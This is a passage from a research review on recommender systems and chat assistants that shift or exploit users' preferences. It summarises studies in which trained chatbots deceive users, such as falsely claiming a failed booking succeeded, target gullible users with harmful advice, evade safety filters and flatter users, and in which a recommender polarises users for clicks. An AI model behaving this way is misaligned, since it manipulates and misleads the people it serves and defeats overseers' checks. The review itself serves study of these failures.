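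Users choose by the same noisy rule as in inverse reinforcement learning. The probability that a user picks an item is proportional to exp(β × value) times how common the item is in the mix. β sets how predictable a user is and depends on the user's current preference, peaking at 1 for a preference of 80° and at 4 for 270°. If a perfect match and its exact opposite are equally common, a user at 80° picks the match about 7 times as often as the opposite, and a user at 270° picks it about 3,000 times as often. Users near 270° yield more engagement because they rarely pick something they dislike.

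The rule for how preferences change comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. The simulated users expect the next feed to be an exaggerated version of the last one, and their preferences drift toward ones that would let them enjoy it. A feed full of 270° content therefore shifts their preferences toward 270°.

Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement, and a myopic one to maximise engagement with only the next recommendation. The first drove users away from their starting preferences and concentrated them in the region where they were most predictable. The myopic one pushed them the same way, but much less. Users who saw random content mostly drifted the other way, toward 80°.

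### Scoring a pick by other preferences

To discourage such steering, designers need a way to measure it. Carroll and colleagues list "safe shifts", changes that they trust not to be very harmful, and penalise the recommender for departing from them, so they don't have to define a bad change. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the natural shift, which they approximate by how the user's preferences would have changed while seeing random content.

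The penalty for each safe shift is

D = Σ (value of the picked item by the user's current preferences − its value by the safe preferences), summed over the steps.

It is large when users enjoy things that they would not have enjoyed under the safe shift. Subtracting a third of each penalty from engagement leaves a third of each of three terms. The penalised recommender therefore maximises the sum of

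- the value of the picks by the user's current preferences, which is engagement
- their value by the user's initial preferences
- their value by the preferences the user would have had after a natural shift.

Suppose a recommender has moved a user's preferences from 130° to 270°, and that without it they would have drifted to 80°, their natural position. An item at 270° is worth 1 by the user's current preferences, −0.77 by the initial ones and −0.98 by the natural ones, a total of −0.75. If the user's preferences had stayed at 130° and the user had picked an item there, the values would have been 1, 1 and 0.64, a total of 2.64.

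These are the average totals over 1,000 simulated runs, in which the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural shift | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

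Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement of the four, so a platform that logged only engagement would have judged it the best. But what its users picked had slightly negative value when measured by their initial preferences.

The penalty raised the far-sighted recommender's combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. This is weak evidence that users were better off, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that same score. Engagement fell by about 30%, to less than the unpenalised myopic recommender achieved. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but a company whose revenue depends on how long users stay might consider it significant.

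The separate scores also show a possible problem with the penalty. Users of the penalised far-sighted recommender picked items that suited their initial preferences (6.21) better than the preferences they had at the time (5.28). If Alice had given up her diet for good reasons, a recommender like this might keep filling her feed with salads. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences fixed, and they combine several standards partly to hedge against this.

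The penalty raised the myopic recommender's engagement instead of lowering it. Neither the penalised nor the unpenalised version was trying to maximise the totals in the table, because both were myopic. Carroll and colleagues call the penalised version's behaviour somewhat arbitrary.

### Learning how users change from old records

A real platform cannot directly observe its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also tried to learn how preferences change by using data that a platform would have, namely what it offered and what users picked.

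They trained a neural network on these records. Given a user's history so far, the network estimates how likely each possible preference is at the next step. The rule for how users pick items then turns this estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next mix of content. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the actual picks, so it requires no direct data on preferences.

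To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the designers let it choose some content and use the network to generate a likely user pick. They add both to the history and repeat. Estimating a natural shift is harder because the existing recommender has already influenced the user. One network estimates the user's initial preferences from their later picks. Another then estimates how those preferences would have changed with random content.

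The data consisted of 10,000 simulated histories of 10 steps each, with 7,500 used for training and the other 2,500 for checking. The recommenders that produced them chose content largely at random, so the histories covered many kinds of feed. A real platform's logs might cover fewer, because they would mostly come from systems already designed to raise engagement.

Carroll and colleagues trained far-sighted recommenders entirely on a learned model of users, then tested them on the original simulated users. The penalised recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The learned model's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked the two correctly and was nearly right about the safer, penalised recommender, but it more than doubled the score of the harmful, unpenalised one.

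The learned model was similarly wrong about the unpenalised recommender in the table above. That recommender's actual score was −0.08 by users' initial preferences and −1.09 by the natural shift, but the learned model estimated 1.28 and 2.05, respectively. Designers who checked only whether the estimated scores were above zero would have missed the problem.

The method also requires designers to know the rule by which users turn preferences into picks. Carroll and colleagues gave the network a somewhat inaccurate rule and found that it still estimated preferences almost as well as exact calculation. Larger errors in the rule made its estimates worse. They suggest that designers could notice a bad rule because it predicts users' picks less accurately. This check would catch some errors, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that very different accounts of a person can predict the same behaviour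 perfectly.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive, and that systems in real settings may not. Their simulated users also have to pick something at every step, so a user who dislikes where their feed is heading cannot close the app.

### Polarising users to win more clicks

The recommender on the circle gained by moving users to a distant region. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that can gain by making users more extreme versions of themselves.

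Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. Each user has a probability of clicking on each source. For example, a strongly left-wing user starts at 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for the other two. Whenever the system recommends a source from the opposing side, the user becomes more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a probability of 0.75. This effect comes from studies in which social media users became more polarised after seeing a lot of content from their opponents.

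The system learned by Q-learning from five simulated users, two left-wing, two right-wing and one centrist. With the left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter, it mainly recommended right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. It then recommended articles they agreed with, exploiting the polarisation it had caused. The learned policy exploited polarisation with every user except the centrist.

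A rough calculation shows why this works. Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to raise the strongly left-wing user's probability of clicking from 0.4 to 0.75. Recommending only left-wing articles for all 30 steps would earn 12 clicks on average. Starting with the eight right-wing articles would earn 17.3, with 0.8 from those eight and 16.5 from the remaining 22. The system earns 2.4 fewer clicks during the first eight steps and makes up the difference after seven more. In a session of 14 steps or fewer, it would earn more by recommending only left-wing articles.

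Kasirzadeh and Evans define *user tampering* by comparing the learned policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things, the system exploits its influence. This test is narrower than the definition of influence in the paper about Alice and Bob because it leaves out accidental side effects. A system that changes people without benefiting from it would learn the same policy either way.

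The simulation uses a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges toward the best policy. The result shows that polarising users is the best policy in this small world, but not whether a larger system would find a similar one. The result also depends on how simulated users are assumed to react to opposing views. If reading those views made people more moderate, the same training would give the recommender no reason to show them early on.

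Making the learning process uninfluenceable would not solve this problem, because the system changes the user, not the way it counts clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore argue that most known remedies for systems that tamper with their own reward function don't carry over to recommenders.

### Myopic systems that invest in the future

Polarising a user loses clicks now but gains them later, so designers might hope to prevent it by making the system myopic. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that this can fail when the rest of the training process rewards later gains. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the data it receives, for instance by changing its users. An incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* if the system would not learn to act on it however long it trained.

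One test is a simple game in which a system repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs it 0.5 immediately and earns it 1 at the next step. A myopic system should always defect, which yields −0.5 per step, even though always cooperating would yield 0. The designers want the system to defect, because cooperating would show that it sacrifices immediate reward for later reward.

Ordinary myopic training passed this test. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, randomly varying every copy's settings. With large populations, the systems often cooperated. Each copy still learned only from immediate reward, but copies that had been cooperating were receiving the benefits at selection time, so they tended to survive.

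A platform may do something similar without intending to. If engineers test several versions of a myopic recommender for a month and keep the one with the most engagement, they select for whatever raised engagement over that month, including any changes in the users.

Some myopic systems failed even without selection. In one experiment, Q-learning with no weight on future reward cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The system usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the reward for having cooperated one step earlier. It could not separate that reward from the effect of its current action, so it estimated that cooperation was about as good as defection.

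Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, which they trained to predict clicks. In the simulation, showing a user an article on a topic always raises that kind of user's interest in the topic, and how much the article interested them affects how often they return. Besides learning about its users, the recommender can therefore become more accurate by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Driving users away changes nobody's preferences, but a platform's average figures might look the same as if interests had changed.

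In 20 trials, population-based training produced more accurate recommenders, larger and faster changes in users' interests, and faster changes in the user base. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Some change also occurred without population-based training, because the simulation's rules guarantee that articles influence readers. Population-based training increased change only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, it reduced change, which suggests that a system has to be fairly good at its task before it can benefit from this kind of influence.

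The researchers tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment. If a learner makes a sacrifice, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. Context swapping greatly reduced cooperation in the game, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

### Drift without any foresight

A system can also change preferences without gaining from patience or selection. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) shows this by mathematical analysis instead of simulation. As in the circle model, preferences and items are directions, and a user likes an item if it is less than 90° from their preference. Each item a user sees moves their preference toward it if they like it and away from it if they dislike it.

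If p is the preference, q the item and η the strength of the effect, the new preference points in the direction

p + η(p · q)q,

where p · q is the cosine of the angle between them. When a recommender repeats the same item, this rule divides the tangent of the angle by 1 + η each time. Suppose η is 0.1 and a user starts 80° away from burger reviews, so their liking for them is only 0.17 on a scale that ends at 1. After 20 burger reviews, the angle is 40° and the liking is 0.76. After 50, the angle is less than 3°.

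Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximising a user's liking for recommendations is almost trivial in this model. The recommender only has to find something the user likes slightly and keep showing it. It doesn't need to plan ahead or learn what the user likes best, because the item it keeps showing becomes the user's favourite.

Suppose that in the model, burger reviews and cooking lessons are at right angles, and Alice starts halfway between them, with a liking of 0.71 for each. Which side of her wins then depends only on which one the app shows more often. Each burger review multiplies the ratio of her liking for burger reviews to her liking for cooking lessons by 1.1, and each cooking lesson divides it by 1.1. If the app alternates between the two, her preferences return to the same balance after every pair. If it shows ten more burger reviews than cooking lessons, her liking for burger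 reviews rises to 0.93 and her liking for cooking lessons falls to 0.36.

The paper generalises this kind of balance. If the available content is varied enough and the user's initial preferences are known, a recommender can choose a mix that keeps those preferences roughly unchanged. The model leaves out boredom, which the paper acknowledges works in the opposite direction. For example, a person who has watched 50 burger reviews may be tired of them.

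Systems that assume fixed preferences can cause such drift too. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a bandit algorithm, a common type of recommender that alternates between trying new things and repeating what has worked. The algorithm treats users' tastes as constant, so it does not plan to change them, but in the paper's model those tastes move toward whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions, it still learns the population's preferences correctly. But when it repeats successful recommendations more and experiments less, it can polarise users.

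### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what large language models (LLMs) learn when their training rewards approval from users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to avoid giving harmful advice. In most of the experiments, another copy of the same model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the behavior in the worst-rated sixteenth.

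In one set of conversations, users talk to a therapy chatbot about problems such as smoking, drinking, gambling, drugs and eating. Many of the users are conflicted. One has been trying to quit smoking for years and has just been diagnosed with high blood pressure, but he believes cigarettes help him keep up at work. Another is in a shop, planning to steal a phone, and writes, "Part of me wants someone to stop me."

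When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked whether she could take medication from her pharmacy and sell it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot praised the plan and advised her to monitor the inventory so nobody would notice.

Williams and colleagues considered it unrealistic that every user would reward such replies, so they made most users give higher ratings to sound advice and only a minority to encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while advising everyone else appropriately. It could recognise them because their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

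Further experiments, in which half the users rewarded encouragement, showed that the chatbot could identify susceptible users without such an obvious sign. In one, the only sign was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another, the profiles and opening messages did not differ between the groups, so the chatbot could tell users apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

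### Which side of the user gives the rating

These results do not show that users' preferences shifted. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour *feedback gaming*, because the chatbot exploits flaws in how users give feedback. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in preferences or values. Each therapy conversation consists of a single reply, and the simulation does not follow the smoker afterwards, so he may still want to quit as much as he did before.

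The simulated user wanted both to smoke and to quit, but the simulated rating rewarded only support for smoking, so the chatbot learned to serve that want instead of the other. Training on such ratings has the same effect as asking Alice what she wants at seven in the evening and never on Sunday.

Two of the other settings come closer to changing what users want. In one, users are unsure whether to try something risky, such as online bingo. If they try it, the simulation gives them a good experience, which can raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to take the risk. The paper acknowledges that this setting is unrealistic because it guarantees that bad decisions feel good in the short term.

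In the other setting, users ask the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always fails. Users give poor ratings when they hear about the error. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to raise doubts about the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Raising doubts was a way to weaken a want that the chatbot could not satisfy, which is the incentive the theory describes. However, a user who gave up the trip might have changed their mind only about the weather.

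The eating conversations also show that harm is hard to measure. The researchers used another language model to judge how harmful the replies were, and it did not count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless it also had information that the user was gullible. Most people would agree on which want the chatbot should support in a smoker or a thief, but the verdict for someone like Alice can depend on what information the judge has about her.

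### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples to each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. But they improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard was working. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same on those tests as the original model, even without the safety examples.

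The researchers also had a different language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data, and tried four versions of this filter. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy conversations, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the chatbot still learned from the remaining borderline ones to encourage users.

In the failed-booking case, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie, but the chatbot learned instead to change what users wanted by talking them out of booking. The filter often missed this, even though the researchers had let it see the failed tool calls and had told it that hiding errors was deceptive. A traveller with a false confirmation will discover the problem at the airport, but someone who was talked into staying at home may never find out why.

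Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers let a trained chatbot write private notes before replying, the notes almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such notes may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so they are weak evidence of an intention to manipulate, but they suggest that a reviewer looking for openly hostile plans would find few.

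The harmful behaviour also appeared in the Gemma-2 family of models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. These are still small models from 2024. The researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no clear increase in harm compared with training on one or two turns. The experiments therefore don't establish whether planning further ahead would make such a chatbot more manipulative. Training on single replies was enough for it to learn to side with the desire that determines the user's rating.

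All the users were simulated, partly because repeatedly deploying such chatbots to real people would raise ethical problems. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad advice. They also chose the 2% figure, so real users may reward such advice more or less often.

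## Studies of people: feeds and conversational assistants

Researchers choose the system's objective in a simulation, but when they study a company's real users from outside, they usually can't see or change it. Most of their experiments vary what a feed or an assistant shows and record what people do or say next. A difference between groups shown different things is an *effect* of the system. An effect alone can't establish an influence incentive, because the incentive is a property of the system's objective. Researchers would also have to know what the objective rewards, show that changing people raises the score, and rule out an equally high-scoring policy that leaves people as they would otherwise have been.

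Studies also differ in what they measure. Logs of posts show what people were exposed to, clicks and time spent show what they did, and surveys show the opinions they are willing to state. Any of these can change while a person's preferences stay the same. For example, Alice might watch fewer burger reviews this week because she lost her phone.

### Answers that move

People's answers drift even when no system is trying to move them. The main analysis in *Moral Change or Noise?*, the study of kidney allocation, covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions, up to three days apart. In each session they made 60 choices between hypothetical patients, and six of the comparisons appeared twice. On average, people departed from their own more frequent answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, compared with about 34% to 38% for someone answering by coin toss.

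If Alice answers differently after two weeks with her assistant, the assistant may not be the cause, so a study needs a comparison group of people who didn't use one.

Drift also makes a learner's estimates outdated. The researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices. With one common method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and weighting of the patients' features were both unstable than for the 147 people for whom both were stable. For the unstable group, the error also tended to grow with the number of questions since training. The study measured stated choices and involved no system with anything to gain, so it provides no evidence about incentives. It also can't separate the effect of time from the effect of answering hundreds of questions about kidneys.

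Showing people a predicted rating pulls their own ratings toward it. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, a 2011 workshop paper by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, reports three laboratory experiments on this effect. In one, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Beforehand, the researchers told some of them that a recommender system had predicted they would rate it 1.5 out of 5, and told others 4.5. Both predictions were made up. The low-prediction group rated the episode 2.78 on average and the high-prediction group 3.48, while people who saw no prediction rated it 3.22. The difference between the low and high groups is 0.71 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect.

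Other participants saw the prediction only after the episode, and the gap was about as large. The number can't have changed how much they enjoyed watching, so it probably influenced them while they were deciding on a rating. When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the gap shrank to 0.25 points, which could have been chance.

A second experiment used a working recommender and 197 new participants. The researchers showed some people the system's real prediction and others the prediction with 1.5 stars added or subtracted. Ratings were 0.40 stars above the real prediction in the inflated group and 0.12 below it in the deflated group. Showing the real prediction had no detectable effect on ratings compared with showing none. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each star added to or subtracted from the displayed prediction moved their ratings by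 about 0.35 stars.

The journal version is titled *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* The experiments measured the ratings people gave shortly after seeing a number on the screen, not what they later chose to watch. Manipulation also suggests that the system has something to gain, but the researchers picked the false numbers themselves.

However, designers often judge a recommender by how close its predictions come to users' ratings. If users move about a third of the way toward the prediction they are shown, a prediction that is wrong by one star looks wrong by only about 0.65 stars. Displaying predictions therefore makes a recommender seem more accurate than it is, and the biased ratings then go back into the system as data. A system rewarded for measured accuracy would benefit slightly from this, like the simulated news recommender that became more accurate by changing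 its readers. In later experiments, reported in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that showing the prediction as a graphic instead of a number reduced the bias, but no design removed it.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2025) tested ways to influence people's answers on purpose. A learner interprets people's comparisons with a formula, and it learns the wrong reward if people don't compare options the way the formula assumes. The study tried showing people the quantities in the formula, training them to follow it, and rewording the question. Each of these brought people's answers closer to the formula. The aim was to change how people express what they want without changing what they want.

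That is a reasonable aim if the formula can include everything a person cares about. Suppose designers taught Alice to compare meal plans by adding up how much she would enjoy each dinner. Her answers would be more consistent and easier to learn from, but they would no longer reflect her wish to be someone who keeps to a diet.

People also adjust their behaviour without any training, because they know a system is learning from it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) studied this with a custom music player, varying what participants knew about its algorithm and what they stood to gain by steering it. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapt their behaviour to recommenders in everyday life. Some said they ignore content they like to avoid getting too much of it.

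Their strategy resembles the one in Shirali's model, where Alice refuses a burger review to get cooking lessons. The survey came right after an experiment about steering an algorithm, which may have made people more likely to recall doing it. But even if the true share is lower, this behavior makes any log of people's choices harder to interpret. When Alice skips a burger review, a learner that assumes her choices reflect her tastes lowers its estimate of how much she likes burgers, though she may like them as much as ever and have skipped the review only to get cooking lessons.

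### Minutes that carry over

Many people want to use their phones less than they do. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how far people act on that wish when they get help. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

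One randomly chosen group got a phone setting, equivalent to Alice's first request, that let them set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the person could not override it on the spot. Nobody paid them to use the feature, but 78% set limits that cut them off and kept doing so into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to have the feature for three weeks.

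*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later account of the same experiment, reports that about 42% of participants wanted no change in their phone use, and about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. A learner that assumed everyone was struggling with temptation would therefore misjudge many people who were content with their phone use.

To test for habits, the researchers offered another randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day below the comparison group's in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes below in the three weeks after that.

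These figures allow a rough estimate of how much later use a platform gains from a habit. The later reductions add up to 31 minutes for every 56 minutes removed during the payments, so cutting an hour of use also cut about 33 minutes over the following six weeks. The experiment only reduced use, but if increases carry over to the same degree, an extra hour today would bring about half an hour more over the next six weeks. A recommender gets credit for that half hour if it plans six weeks ahead, but not if it counts only today's minutes.

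It is also hard to tell whether a habit is a preference shift. Former heavy users may have wanted the apps less or found something else to do in the evening. Allcott and colleagues point out that habit formation can reflect learning that benefits the user. But a habit that carries over for weeks is a problem for methods such as Agarwal and colleagues', which treats slow effects on return visits as a sign of benefit.

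Participants predicted the carry-over quite accurately but hardly acted on it. People who knew the payments were coming had a reason to cut down early, since a weaker habit would make the paid weeks easier. Their early response was about 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who fully account for habits.

Allcott and colleagues combined the results in an economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the 22 minutes that people cut when they could set limits, because in the model each day's overuse strengthens the next day's demand. The estimate depends on assumptions such as how quickly habits fade, and on treating the amount people would choose in advance as the right amount, the same value judgement that two-self models make. The estimated effect also varied widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for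 22% of participants to more than 100 for 13%.

Using the apps less helped people modestly. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people concentrated better. Changes in happiness, anxiety and depression were too small to detect. The participants had answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and short videos have become much more common since 2020, so the figures may be different now.

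This is strong behavioural evidence that many people are conflicted about their phones. But the researchers never changed a feed, so it doesn't show what any ranking algorithm does to users or gains from them. Allcott and colleagues report that in March 2026 a US court found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. That finding concerns choices people at the companies made, but a ranking algorithm could learn to build habits without anyone choosing that, or could fail to learn it even if someone hoped it would.

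### Switching a feed on and off

Experiments on the ranking itself give more direct evidence. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is an audit comparing what Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people with what they said they wanted. The audit surveyed 806 users in early 2023 about posts from their ranked feeds and from a chronological version. The ranked feed contained more angry posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking picked.

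The audit measured the posts people saw and their stated preferences over a short period. It shows a system favoring what people click on over what they say they want, which can happen without any change in what they click on or say they want. When the researchers ranked posts by users' stated preferences, the feed became less hostile but may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

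In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a ranked feed changes opinions. In the summer of 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample has 4,965 people. Some had to switch the algorithm on, some had to switch it off, and the rest kept the feed they were already using.

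| Share of users who | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

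Switching the algorithm on changed every outcome in the table, while switching it off changed none of them detectably. Users who switched it on also gave more priority to issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Party loyalty and hostility toward the other party did not change in either direction.

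These are stated opinions, mostly about events in the news. The question about priorities comes closest to a conflict within one person. A voter can care about both crime and health care, and a feed that keeps showing crime may lead the voter to rank it first without changing how much they care about either.

The result helps to explain an earlier one. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. The change reduced engagement and altered the political content people saw, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Because the experiment only switched the algorithm off, it would not have detected any lasting change in opinion that the ranked feed had already caused. Many readers nevertheless took it as evidence that feed algorithms don't affect opinions.

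Gauthier and colleagues found one way such a change can last. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed fewer posts from news organisations and more from political activists, and it favoured conservative posts. People who switched it on started to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feed too. In that feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had stayed chronological.

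A month of recommendations would then leave Alice subscribed to six burger channels, so she would keep getting burger reviews even after turning the recommendations off. Her appetite might fade quickly if somebody cleared her subscriptions, or it might not. The experiment on X doesn't show which would happen, because nobody removed the new follows to see whether people's opinions would revert.

The researchers infer persistence by comparing users who had been on the chronological feed before the experiment with users who had been on the algorithmic one. They did not switch the algorithm on and later off for the same people. The two groups had chosen their feeds, or at least hadn't changed the default, and they differ in age, education and news habits. The results held up when the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics. But people who seek out a chronological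 feed may also react more strongly to losing it, and survey questions might not reveal that.

The missing effect isn't due to a lack of data, because the group that started on the algorithm was about three times as large as the other group. In the table, that group's opinions are also closer to those of people who had just switched the algorithm on than to those of people who had never used it. We would expect this if the algorithm had already affected them, but it could also reflect differences between the people who choose each feed.

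X's algorithm raised engagement, but that doesn't show it had an incentive to make users more conservative. The posts it chose had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, and livelier posts could account for the whole gain, whether or not users' opinions changed. To establish an influence incentive, researchers would have to show that users became more active *because* their views had changed, or that X's system would have learned a different policy if views could not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the second test on their simulated recommender, but outside researchers can't retrain X's system.

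The political direction might also come from the owner's wishes rather than from anything the system learned about users. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences, but they also cite an earlier study that found the feed algorithm introduced in 2016, under different ownership, already favoured right-wing content. Opinions in 2023 changed mostly among Republicans and independents, who were presumably more open to what the algorithm promoted.

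### Assistants trained on hearts

For assistants, company researchers have sometimes published both the training objective and the result. Meta let users of its chatbot press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as part of the reward for a 70-billion-parameter language model. The rest of the reward came from models of helpfulness and safety trained on expert annotators' judgements.

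They made three versions, each giving the predicted hearts a different weight, and randomly assigned real users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 0.72% | none |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 2.8% | −16% |

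The version with the highest weight got 28% more hearts. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The absolute increase is small, because only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The significance test assumes that prompts are independent, although Meta randomised users, who may have sent many prompts each. That matters little for the 28% result, but it could matter for the 9.7% increase at the lower weight, which only narrowly passed the usual threshold.

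Part of the gain came from saying goodbye more often. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version trained most heavily on hearts began to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, sometimes in several turns in a row. In one example, the version with the lower weight answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often.

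A platform that wanted longer conversations would not have chosen this behaviour. The model was creating the moment when people usually give hearts, much as Alice's assistant gains by asking her what she wants at seven in the evening. Since the objective is known and the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, the study shows that training on real users' reactions can train a model to elicit the reaction itself. The study recorded reactions and features of the replies but not preferences, so it does not show whether a user who gave a heart to a warm goodbye wanted anything different the next morning.

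Even so, rewarding hearts favours some of a person's wants over others. Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom react warmly to being refused. They relied on the separate safety reward to correct this. Alice is unlikely to press the heart when her assistant refuses her a burger, even though she asked it to refuse. A safety model trained to detect harmful content would not flag a burger, so nothing in the reward would favour her diet.

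The reward also covers only one reply at a time, so making Alice easier to please next month doesn't increase it. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They suggest retention and trust as future signals, but warn that such long-term signals are much harder to predict. Training on retention directly would lengthen the period over which a change in the user could increase the reward.

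OpenAI encountered a related problem at a much larger scale. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and within days it withdrew the update because the model flattered users and endorsed doubtful plans. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

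Several things changed at once in this incident, and OpenAI did not publish a test of each change, so its account of the cause is an informed diagnosis rather than an experimental result. It supports the same limited conclusion as Meta's study, that users' approval can reward a system for agreeing with them. How the flattery affected the people who received it is a separate question.

### Advice that people like

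In the 2025 paper *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, including in cases that involved deception or other harm. They then ran experiments with 1,604 people. Some read about a dispute, and others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either flattering or not.

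People who got the flattering replies became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

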